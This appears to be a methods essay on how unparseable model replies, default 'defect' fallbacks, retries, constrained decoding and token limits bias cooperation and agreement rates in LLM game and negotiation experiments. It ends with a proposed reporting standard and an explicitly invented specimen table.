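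This is probably not what happened. If attempts are independent, GPT-5.2 would have to fail on about 55 per cent of them to lose 30 per cent of decisions after two attempts. A bulleted description of a player is unlikely to stop a capable model from naming a valid action. In Andric's experiments, the same model gave a valid action on every turn of the three main cells with reasoning switched on. The list may instead have made the instruction to exploit the opponent more prominent. The published cooperation rates fit both explanations, but a count of substituted moves in each condition would distinguish them.

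### Recoding every failure against the conclusion

Andric's study kept the information needed for such a count. Five agents bargain for up to 15 turns over a financial regulation or a plan for electricity cuts. On each turn, one agent chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit. If they do not agree, an authority decides. The program records "oppose" when a reply is empty or contains no valid action, or when the server returns an error, and it tags the entry with the reason.

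A fixed rule then classifies the negotiation from its last ten turns. The negotiation counts as a compromise if at least 30 per cent of those turns are concessions and the concessions come from at least two agents. It counts as a consensus if at least 80 per cent of those turns are support or concessions and so is every turn in the latest full round. If neither condition holds and no agent has left, it counts as ending without agreement.

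In Andric's negotiation experiments, models without structured notes failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs, whether or not they used a reasoning mode. When the agents kept private notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Replacing unparseable replies with "oppose" biases the results towards the main finding, so Andric cannot argue that the bias works against it and makes three checks instead.

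A single substituted move can decide how a negotiation is classified, because three concessions in the last ten turns are enough for a compromise and two are not. Andric points out that a failed reply does not by itself produce the no-agreement label, since the label also depends on the other turns, but this offers little protection. A fallback can also contribute to apparent softening, although Andric argues that it can't invent the signs seen in many runs because these require a real move of support or concession. The measure looks for an agent that first opposes or counters and later supports or concedes, and a fallback can supply the opposition.

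The second check counts failures. In the nine main cells with reasoning, replies without a valid action account for at most 5.3 per cent of turns, and failures of all kinds for at most 8.9 per cent. Andric describes the failures as scattered, though in one cell 57 per cent of them fell in the last five turns, a third of the negotiation. Andric also notes that GPT-5.2's replies in these cells were all readable and that it still never reached agreement. This shows that a model can fail to agree without any parsing failures, but not how much the failures affected DeepSeek V3.2, which had more of them.

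The third check, worst-case recoding, is the most useful. Andric changed every failed turn to "concede", the action most favourable to agreement, and classified each whole negotiation again. A cell passes if it still has far fewer agreements than the cells with notes after recoding. Recoding changed none of the outcomes for GPT-5.2 or for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the main cells. The table gives the results for DeepSeek, with 15 runs in each cell.

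| Negotiation | Turns that failed for any reason | Agreements as recorded | Agreements after recoding | Agreements with notes and no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rules, divided industry | 4.9% | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Financial rules, united industry | 8.9% | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Electricity cuts | 6.7% | 0 | 3 | 14 |

The last column comes from the original records, which count every failed turn as opposition. The test therefore treats failures as favourably as possible in the cells without agreement and as unfavourably as possible in the cells with agreement, yet a large gap remains in all three negotiations.

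### The cells that failed the test

Three other cells, all with heavy reasoning, failed the test. Andric doesn't list them together, but two are probably those with Gemini at its highest reasoning setting. The model gave a valid action in only 58 and 56 per cent of the turns in those cells, and recoding turned 14 of 15 runs into agreements. Andric's measure of variety runs from 0, for a single repeated action, to 1, for an even mix of all five. In the financial negotiation, Gemini's score rose from 0.10 at the medium setting to 0.45 at the highest, partly because the program inserted "oppose" among the model's own "counter" moves when it failed to give a valid action.

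Another badly affected cell, and probably the third to fail, combined private notes with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 reached agreement in 5 of 15 runs of the same negotiation with notes alone, but in none with both. However, 64 per cent of the turns in that cell were opposition substituted for unreadable replies, so the outcomes don't show that reasoning cancels the benefit of the notes. A run counted as a compromise only if at least three of its last ten turns were concessions, and on average the model supplied the action in fewer than four of those ten.

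In an earlier batch of runs, the server returned an error on every turn of GPT-5.2's three electricity cells, so the record contained only "oppose". All 45 runs would have counted as ending without agreement, which was also the study's main finding for models without notes. The tags revealed the errors, and Andric discarded the batch and reran it. GPT-5.2 with notes then reached agreement in 13 of 15 runs.

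### Why recoding does not replay a negotiation

Recoding, like re-reading the record of a repeated game, cannot change how the other players responded. In Andric's negotiations, each agent's prompt includes the last five turns, so a substituted "oppose" stays visible long enough for all five agents to see it.

In one of Andric's tests with scripted agents, each agent supports a deal only after seeing others soften a certain number of times, between three and five. These agents reached agreement in 7 of 15 runs. If the program had replaced one softening move with opposition, an agent close to its threshold might never have supported the deal. Similarly, DeepSeek reached three agreements after recoding, but it might have reached more if every reply had been readable.

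Andric repeated the analysis using only runs with no failed turns, so no agent could have responded to a substituted move. With reasoning, DeepSeek had seven such runs in the divided-industry negotiation and five in the electricity one, and none ended in agreement. These samples are small, and zero agreements in five runs is compatible with a true agreement rate as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Runs without failures may also be atypical.

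The better evidence comes from new negotiations, in which Andric reran DeepSeek's three reasoning cells with a higher token limit. Replies without a valid action fell to at most 1.8 per cent of turns, yet 43 of the 45 new runs still ended without agreement. The rerun did not remove the problem entirely, since failures of all kinds affected up to about 6 per cent of the turns in a cell.

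## Retries, enforced formats and token limits

An experimenter can try to prevent unparseable replies instead of replacing them, by asking the model again, having the server block text that breaks the format, or raising the token limit. Each method lowers the fallback rate, but some also change which choices are recorded, which can make the result less accurate than a fixed fallback would.

### Retrying until a reply parses

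Suppose a model playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma replies in JSON 40 per cent of the time and in prose otherwise. It cooperates in 30 per cent of the JSON replies and 90 per cent of the prose replies. Every reply contains a clear choice, but the parser accepts only JSON.

| Rule | Calculation | Recorded cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Read every reply | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Retry until JSON appears | 0.3 | 0.30 |
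| Record prose as "defect" | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Record prose as "cooperate" | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 | 0.72 |

Retrying until a reply fits the format records only the choices the model makes when it keeps to the format. This gives the same cooperation rate as excluding the prose replies, so the error is again f(p − u), where f is the share of prose replies, p is the cooperation rate in readable replies and u is the rate in prose replies. Here the error is 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.36. It disappears if format and choice are unrelated.

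The fallback rate does not reveal this. With up to ten attempts per decision, the limit that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used, all ten would fail only 0.6 per cent of the time. Worst-case bounds based on that rate run from 0.298 to 0.304, far below the true value of 0.66. Bounds based on the first attempts run from 0.12 to 0.72, a range that includes the true value. A program that retries therefore needs to keep the first reply to every request.

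Retrying still has two advantages over excluding unreadable replies. A repeated game can continue without an invented move, and conditions with many parsing failures keep their full weight in the pooled results.

An identical retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' cells, GPT-5.4 mini put several JSON objects in its reply at 132 of 628 steps (21 per cent). The program repeated each request unchanged, and 41 of the 132 retries (31 per cent) failed in the same way. The higher rate on retries suggests that some prompts were more likely than others to cause the fault. With greedy decoding, an identical request will usually produce the same unreadable reply.

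### Retries that change the prompt

Many programs add a reminder or an error message before retrying. This can fix a fault that an identical retry would repeat, but the model then makes its choice with extra text that was not in the prompts for the other decisions.

The wording of a retry message can affect the model's next choice. In *EMHO* (2026), a study of programs that control embodied agents, the software responds to an invalid navigation action with a note that tells the model to choose "a different valid navigation action". After a formatting error, it asks for "the smallest repair that restores the expected JSON shape". In a game with two moves, a message like the first could push a model towards defection if it had written "Cooperate" with a formatting fault. The second is safer because it asks the model to keep its answer, but researchers must compare the two replies to check whether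 it did.

A program can also have a second model convert the failed reply into the required format. Tam and colleagues sent unparseable replies to Claude 3 Haiku for reformatting, which raised scores in JSON and in YAML, another data format. In the worked example, a perfect converter would recover the true rate of 0.66, because it would read the prose choices instead of drawing new ones. However, the converter is a model-based parser, so it can output a choice that the reply didn't contain.

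### Enforcing the format during generation

Constrained decoding stops a model from writing text that breaks a format. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure, which repeats for every token.

1. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next.
2. A parser that has followed the text so far lists the tokens that the format permits at that point.
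3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The program picks a token from what remains and adds it to the text.

The experimenter needs access to the model's token probabilities for this, or a provider that runs the procedure itself. Several providers now do.

In the worked example, enforcing JSON would make every reply start with a curly bracket. The model would then cooperate 30 per cent of the time, as it already does in replies that start that way. Enforcing JSON therefore removes every prose reply but gives the same wrong cooperation rate as retrying.

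Constrained decoding and retrying can give different results. Suppose "A" means cooperate, "B" means defect, and only those two letters are permitted as replies. Without constraint, the model would write the following replies.

| Reply | Share of replies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 30% | Cooperate |
| "A rational player would defect, so B." | 30% | Defect |
| "B" | 40% | Defect |

The true cooperation rate is 30 per cent. Retrying discards the middle row and gives 30/70, or 43 per cent. Constrained decoding gives 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of replies start with the token "A". Since "A" is a permitted reply, the program does not change that probability and then forces the reply to end. Half of the recorded cooperation therefore comes from replies that would have argued for defection.

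Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and derived a correction. To match the result of discarding invalid replies, the program must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would finish with a permitted reply. In the example, that chance is one half after "A" and one after "B". The weights become 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which give "A" a probability of 43 per cent after rescaling. Ordinary constrained decoding treats the chance as one whenever a permitted ending exists.

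Their demonstration used a format that allowed 00000 and every five-digit binary string beginning with 1. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90 per cent of the time without the constraint and only 30 per cent with it. The model was about equally likely to begin with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the format allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simpler calculation for the same format. If a model is equally likely to write any string, each of the 17 permitted ones should appear 1/17 of the time, but constrained decoding produces 00000 half the time.

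Park and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that learns from earlier samples how often each opening leads to a permitted reply. Its output gradually approaches the distribution obtained by discarding invalid replies, which in a game is the distribution from retrying. Even a perfect version would therefore give 43 per cent here instead of 30, and 0.30 instead of 0.66 in the JSON example.

Constrained decoding also prevents a model from refusing, unless the format includes a value such as "no answer". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, which often declined to judge people in Pires and colleagues' study, would have had to write "good" or "bad". Their failure rate would have been zero because their refusals would have been replaced by judgments. A reply can also still be cut off at the token limit, even if it has followed the format up to that point.

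### Whether required formats change answers

A required format can change a model's choice as well as its wording, because each token depends on the text before it. Tam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo join the last letters of several words, using a mode that guarantees valid JSON. In every reply, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Fontana and colleagues' prompt for the prisoner's dilemma also asks for "action" before "reason". The order probably matters less for models that reason in hidden text first.

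Parsing failures explain only some of the losses that Tam and colleagues found. Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower with JSON on the last-letter task, although only 0.15 per cent of its JSON replies failed to parse. On the GSM8K word problems, 60 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies failed to parse, which probably accounts for most of its fall from 87 to 23 per cent correct when the prompt specified the JSON fields. On classification tasks, which, like games, have a fixed list of answers, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better.

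In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic questions, and looked for an answer in the text even when the format was wrong.

| Condition | Replies in the required format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
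| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from the request for a format. Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. When Lee and colleagues required a format, the models gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly without one, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A game has no correct answer, so such changes could raise the cooperation rate, lower it or cancel out.

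The newer commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt requested a format, and often scored slightly higher. But when the provider enforced XML, another structured format, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. It stopped doing the calculations and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5. A strict parser would accept the placeholder replies, so the fallback rate would not reveal the problem.

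The method used to obtain the format also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 60 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text and 51 per cent in JSON mode, a difference that could be due to chance. It solved 34 per cent when the prompt contained long JSON instructions, and 10 per cent when a mechanism forced its reasoning into structured parameters.

A literature search found no experiment that varied only the reply format and measured choices in a game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and Ye and colleagues each changed the format of a player's description in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found effects on cooperation. That description is part of the prompt, so these results do not show how requiring a reply format would affect choices.

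The closest evidence on choices comes from *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether an emotional story changed eight models' approve-or-deny decisions. The story's effect was −0.5 percentage points with JSON and −0.8 with free text, and no model showed a significant difference between the two formats. This suggests that the format did not alter the models' response to the story, but the overall approval rate could still differ between formats. The analysis included all 2,880 free-text decisions but only 2,765 of the 2,880 JSON decisions, so requiring a format did not guarantee more usable replies.

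Lee and colleagues also tested a two-request method, in which they let the model answer freely and then asked it to put the answer into the required format. Compared with a single formatted reply, this raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning before a formatted reply raised it in 43 and lowered it in 11. In a game, the two-request method would remove most formatting failures without affecting how the model reaches its first choice. However, it takes twice as many requests, and the model can still make a mistake in the conversion.

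### Tool calls and option probabilities

A model can also submit its move as a tool call, for example by calling a function named `play` with "cooperate" as its argument. The provider's software then finds the call, so the experimenter doesn't have to write a parser. That software can fail too, as Wang and Sang's server did when it detected no calls from any of five models. The model may also answer in prose instead of calling the function. Some providers let the experimenter require a call, but requiring one has the same drawbacks as any other enforced format.

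If the experimenter has access to the model's token probabilities, the program doesn't need to parse a reply. It sends a prompt that ends where the answer should begin, reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, and divides each by their sum. This avoids empty, truncated and malformed replies, and it gives the probability of each choice from one request instead of an estimate from many.

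However, the first token may not reveal the choice. In the example with "A rational player would defect, so B.", this method gives 60 per cent cooperation, the same error as constrained decoding. It also prevents the model from reasoning before it chooses, unless the program generates the reasoning first. The experimenter should check the sum of the two probabilities as well as their ratio. If "A" and "B" together have a probability of only 5 per cent, the ratio describes replies that the model rarely gives. A high sum does not prove that the method works, since in the example the sum is 100 per cent and the measured cooperation is still wrong.

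### Token limits

Raising the token limit prevents truncation and is less likely than the other remedies to change the model's choice. An ordinary limit only cuts the text off, so raising it doesn't affect replies that would have fitted under the old limit.

The higher limit has to apply from the first attempt. In the earlier example, the true cooperation rate was 74 per cent, a fifth of the replies were unreadable, and 80 per cent of the readable replies were cooperative. If the unreadable replies were all truncated, retrying them under the same limit gives a measured rate of 80 per cent, because only short replies are counted. Retrying them under a higher limit still gives 78.8 per cent, because most retries produce a short reply instead of the long one that was cut off.

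Providers usually return a stop reason with each reply, which shows whether the model ended the reply itself or reached the token limit. The program should check it before parsing, since a lenient parser can extract an action from an argument that broke off before its conclusion. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore count every truncated reply as invalid. If an unreadable reply ended normally, a higher limit would not help. All of GPT-5.4 mini's replies with several JSON objects had ended this way.

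Changing how much a model reasons is a riskier way to avoid the limit, because it can also change the model's behaviour. Abrahamsson and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning effort set to "none" and then to "low". They lost about the same number of groups each time (20 and 22 of 50), but the share of the remaining groups in which a model read another's note fell from 22 of 30 to 7 of 28. The two sets of remaining groups covered partly different tasks, but among the 17 tasks that remained in both runs, the count fell from 12 to 5, so the setting probably changed behaviour. With GPT-5 nano, raising the effort from "minimal" to "low" cut the losses from 28 groups to none, and the rate of reading was nearly the same (19 of 22 and 42 of 50).

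In real-time games, a higher token limit lets each reply take up more of the playing time. Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), in *GPTNT*, had pairs of models defuse a bomb in a video game whose clock kept running while they wrote. In early tests, models often used more than 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn, or about a minute of play. The researchers therefore switched hidden reasoning off and allowed 1,000 tokens for the visible reasoning and the action together. Their program responds to any error by waiting. Because waiting is sometimes the correct move, readers can't tell from the recorded actions alone whether a model chose to wait or made an error.

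### The same request by two routes

The failure rate can depend on the service that carries the request, even when the prompt, parser and token limit are fixed. In a later series of Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the original program reached GPT-5.4 mini through one gateway and received a single JSON object at each of 3,199 steps. The rebuilt program used OpenRouter and received 719 replies each containing several JSON objects. Both programs requested the same model with the same reasoning effort and token limit.

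The 50-request test described earlier was meant to find the cause. One of its two OpenRouter runs included the original temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is, and the other omitted it. Both runs produced the fault, so the setting was not responsible. The faults occurred on different requests in the two runs. OpenAI's own service reported which dated version of the model had replied, but OpenRouter returned only the general name. The difference between the two services could therefore come from a change to the request in transit or from a different version of the model.

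The lost replies were not a random sample of the model's decisions. In the cell with the 132 failed first attempts, half of the rejected replies (87 of 173) began with an operation to save a note, so the parser was often removing models just as they were about to share information. In the 29 groups that survived, a model with half of the shared calculation saved a note in 10, and a model read another's note in 6. Through the other gateway, each happened in 33 of 50 groups. Abrahamsson and colleagues cannot say how much of these differences the failures caused, because nobody knows what the removed models would have done next.

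## What a published experiment should report

To judge a cooperation rate, readers need to know how many moves came from the fallback. A paper can disclose its fallback without reporting that number, and general guidance on language-model studies mainly covers methods and settings.

### What existing guidance asks for

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) introduced GUIDE-LLM, which a panel of 80 researchers drew up for behavioural and social science studies that use language models. Under item E.2, researchers should describe any filtering, reformatting or other processing of a model's output. According to the item's explanation, they should report how they handled formatting errors and empty replies, whether a script or a person made the corrections, and whether they excluded or reinterpreted any data.

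Researchers who answer E.2 honestly would disclose any fallback they know about, but not necessarily how often the program used it. Ye and colleagues state that failed replies become "defect", which is the kind of answer E.2 calls for, but readers can't tell from this how many of the defections in the bulleted-list condition came from the model. E.2 is even less help with an exception handler that silently turns every error into "defect", because researchers can't report a fallback they don't know was used.

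Under item F.1, researchers report whether they have shared their code. A reader with the code can find a fallback that the paper omits. But running the code again produces new replies, so only the original logs show how often the fallback replaced a reply in the published data. F.1 mentions logs and transcripts as examples of shared material, but researchers can answer "yes" after sharing only code, and GUIDE-LLM lists conversation transcripts as optional.

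Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, urge political and social scientists to publish the failures of language models. They ask for at least the model, the date, the means of access, the settings (including the token limit) and the complete prompts. A low token limit might make a reader suspect truncation, but nothing else on this list would point to a fallback. The advice is also for researchers who have noticed a failure, and a silent fallback hides failures from them. The paper's warning about overinterpretation is more relevant, as it concerns researchers who take a low-level fault, such as a poor prompt, as evidence that language models lack an ability. Treating a substituted "defect" as a sign of an uncooperative model is a similar mistake.

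*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* argues that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it, in which researchers repeat a simulation with reasonable changes to its design. Exploratory results would need the fewest tests, claims about mechanisms more, and policy advice the most.

Such an audit can detect the effect of a fallback without identifying the cause. In the paper's tests, the same change moved cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. As with Ye and colleagues' result, cooperation rates alone don't show whether the difference comes from the models' choices or from their failure rates. An audit can also miss the effect. If a fifth of the replies fail in every version of a simulation, a "defect" fallback may lower every cooperation rate by a similar amount, and the result will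 look robust. Researchers would catch this if they also varied the fallback, for instance by running the simulation once with "defect" and once with "cooperate".

### Studies that counted their failures

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how winning or losing money would feel and to choose between gambles and sure amounts. Their completed GUIDE-LLM checklist gives more detail than E.2 requires. To find a choice, their parser looks for a tag, then for the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B", then for a final letter. When the models made one choice per request, the program recorded which of these steps found it. They also report in the checklist that 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing from the main data.

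A reader can use that count to calculate the largest direct effect the missing choices could have. The smallest cells contain 1,350 choices (30 simulated participants with 45 choices each), so even if all 39 missing choices came from one such cell, they could directly shift its choice rate by at most 2.9 percentage points. However, Marks and Vollberg did not keep the replies that yielded no value, so nobody can check whether a better parser would have read them.

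Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, decided how to treat missing replies before they collected their main data. Twelve models each recommended one of five invented hotels, in JSON. If a reply failed to parse, the program retried up to twice with a stricter format reminder, then excluded the decision if no reply could be parsed. The researchers planned to test whether failures depended on the hotels, the traveller, the prompt or the model. If any model failed more than 5 per cent of the time, they would flag it and report worst-case bounds.

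Only 15 of 61,459 calls failed, too few for the planned analysis. All 15 came from Phi-3 mini, a small model, on a task that asked for a ranked top three instead of a single choice. Phi-3 mini failed in 5.1 per cent of its 297 calls on that task and 0.26 per cent of its calls overall. The ranking task was not part of the main analysis, so these failures can't have affected the main results.

The published rates count only decisions that failed on every attempt, so they do not show how many recommendations followed a reminder. Baig and colleagues also checked parsing in a pilot of 50 calls per model, but the pilot used the main task, so it could not have revealed the problem with rankings.

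Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, set a limit on the difference in failure rates between conditions. They gave six models several reports about a hidden fact, some from the same source, and asked for the probability that the fact was true. Their program resends a request once after a network or server error, but it does not retry a refusal, a truncated reply or a reply without a valid number, which avoids the bias of retrying until a reply fits the format. For these replies, the program records the prior probability stated in the prompt and flags the entry.

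The flag is necessary because the substitute can look like an ordinary answer. GPT-6 Luna, the only one of the six models to fail, gave the prior itself in 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers to the basic version of the prompt. It failed on 11 of 14,400 requests, with nine refusals and two truncated replies. The largest gap between two conditions was 0.27 percentage points, within the researchers' limit of one point. Shao and colleagues also repeated their two main tests using only complete cases, and neither conclusion changed.

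A limit on the gap in failure rates between conditions suits comparisons, because a fixed fallback creates a false difference proportional to that gap when failed replies resemble readable ones. But the failure rates themselves also need a limit. If 20 per cent of replies fail in each of two conditions, the gap is zero, but the worst-case range for the difference in cooperation is still 40 points wide.

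### A minimum standard

The following list combines good practice from these studies with the information a reader needs to detect the errors that parsers, retries and fallbacks can cause. It is not an established standard.

1. The parser's code and the retry rule, including the text of any reminder. Two parsers can extract different actions from the same reply, and a reminder can influence the model's next choice.
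2. The fallback and the direction in which it pushes the main result. A statement that the program "handled" invalid replies does not tell a reader whether the cooperation rate is too high or too low.
3. The number of first-try, retried, repaired and substituted moves in each cell, and in each round of a repeated game. The substituted moves determine the size of the possible error. Retries can favour one action over another, and repairs can misread a reply. The round matters because an early substitution can affect more of the later moves.
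4. Every raw reply, including the failed ones, with its stop reason. Other researchers need the failed replies to test a better parser, and the stop reason separates truncated replies from those the model ended itself.
5. A field in the data that marks each move's origin. With this field, a reader can remove or recode the substituted moves and find the point at which a repeated game first departed from the players' choices.
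6. The main results calculated from all recorded moves, from valid moves only, and under worst-case assumptions, with a definition of "valid". If a claim holds under all three treatments, a reader does not have to decide which one is right.

Worst-case figures are not enough for a repeated game. Researchers should also report results for the games that had no substitutions, or replay the affected games from the first substituted move.

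A definition in Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), *Belief-State Engine*, suggests a simple way to provide the fifth item. Their parser returns either a permitted action or a special symbol for "no action", which they say software typically resolves with a default action or a retry. An experiment can store the parser's result and the recorded move in separate fields, so that the substitute does not overwrite the failure. The entry for a substituted move might then look like this, with `null` meaning that the parser found nothing:

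```
{"game": 17, "round": 4, "player": "A",
 "attempts": 2, "stop_reason": "token limit",
 "parsed_action": null,
 "origin": "substituted",
 "recorded_action": "Defect"}
```

### A specimen table

The next table gives invented results for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a "defect" fallback. Models X and Y each made 1,000 decisions with the game described neutrally and 1,000 with it described as a business deal. "Repaired" means the program fixed a formatting fault in the first reply. The valid-only rate excludes only substituted moves.

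| Cell | First-try | Retried | Repaired | Substituted | Cooperation as recorded | Valid only | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, neutral | 970 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 79.2–80.2% |
| X, business | 962 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 49.4% | 50.0% | 49.4–50.6% |
| Y, neutral | 965 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 69.3% | 70.0% | 69.3–70.3% |
| Y, business | 700 | 90 | 50 | 160 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 58.8–74.8% |

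Suppose a paper claims the business description makes both models less cooperative. A reader can accept this for model X, because its cooperation falls by 29.8 points as recorded, by 30 points among valid moves, and by at least 28.6 points in the worst case. Retried and repaired moves make up at most 2.6 per cent of either cell, so they could not explain the fall.

The results do not support the claim for model Y. The recorded fall of 10.5 points is about five standard errors and would pass an ordinary significance test, but the valid moves show no fall. The description may still have affected Y, because nobody knows what the model would have chosen in the 160 failed replies. Depending on those choices, the change could be anything from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 5.5.

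The retried moves add to the uncertainty about Y. In the business cell, 90 choices came from a later attempt, and the first attempts may have favoured a different action. If the first replies are unavailable, a cautious reader would treat these 90 choices as unknown too, which widens the cell's worst-case range from 16 to 25 points.

One claim about model Y still holds, which is that the business description has a smaller effect on it than on X. Whatever moves are substituted, X's cooperation falls by at least 28.6 points and Y's by at most 11.5. A cell with many failures can still support a claim if the difference is large enough.

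### Why one threshold is not enough

The example experiment has 192 substituted moves in 4,000 decisions, or 4.8 per cent, so it would pass a 5 per cent limit on the overall failure rate even though 160 of those moves are in one cell. If an experiment has k cells of equal size and an overall rate of F, the rate in a single cell can be as high as k × F, up to 100 per cent. With 20 such cells, the overall rate could be only 5 per cent even if every move in one cell was a substitute.

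The hotel study applied its 5 per cent limit to each model separately. This is stricter than a single limit for the whole experiment, but it still allows a high failure rate in one task. The study planned 5,724 calls per model, so 286 could fail without exceeding the limit. If all 286 failures were among the 297 calls of the ranking task, that task's failure rate would be 96 per cent.

Applying the limit to each cell would prevent this, but 5 per cent may still be too high for a small effect. If a model cooperates 80 per cent of the time, a "defect" fallback could create a false difference of 4 points within that limit, enough to explain a reported 3-point effect but not a 30-point one.

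A better limit depends on the reported difference. With a "defect" fallback, the more cooperative cell stays ahead even in the worst case if its recorded lead is larger than the other cell's fallback rate. In the specimen table, X's lead of 29.8 points easily passes this test against a fallback rate of 1.2 per cent, but Y's lead of 10.5 points fails against a rate of 16 per cent. With a "cooperate" fallback, the lead must be larger than the more cooperative cell's fallback rate. This test applies to one-shot decisions and does not allow for sampling error, which needs a separate calculation.

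Experiments with repeated games should also report the number of substituted moves in each round, because the fallback rate for a whole cell doesn't show when the substitutions happened. Suppose two models play 100 games of ten rounds, making 2,000 moves, and 2 per cent of the moves are substitutes. If all 40 substitutes fall in the last round, they cannot affect any other move. If they fall in the first round of 40 different games, they can affect the next nine rounds in 40 per cent of the games.

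### Storage, privacy and effort

Storing the replies takes little disk space. A reply of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes, so 40,000 of them need about 160 megabytes before compression. Hidden reasoning can make the files much larger, but providers do not always return it. Marks and Vollberg stored it when they received it.

Repeating a cell with many failures may also be affordable. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on model access. The 57,600 answers that Shao and colleagues collected from four commercial models cost $99.45, of which $80 went to Claude Opus 5.5. Long games cost more per decision because each new prompt repeats the game's history.

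Games played only between models usually involve no personal data. Marks and Vollberg answered "not applicable" to the checklist's privacy item because their prompts contained only invented sums of money. When people play against models, a model's reply may repeat something a participant wrote, and the participant may not have agreed to have it published. Researchers can remove identifying details or restrict access to the replies. They can still publish the counts and the origin of each move if the move records do not identify anyone.

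Most of the extra work is saving information the program already has, such as the number of attempts, whether it used the fallback and, usually, the stop reason. Adding these fields before the experiment starts takes a few lines of code, but researchers may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards. For similar reasons, GUIDE-LLM recommends filling in the checklist during a study rather than at the end.

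Checking the parser against human readings takes longer. At half a minute per reply, one person needs two and a half hours to read 300 replies, and an experiment with many models or languages needs a sample from each. A small study could start with the failed replies and the cells behind its main claim, then add a random sample of accepted replies to look for choices the parser misread. If the logs contain no retries, repairs or substitutions, the paper can state that and the number of decisions in one sentence instead of including the table of counts.
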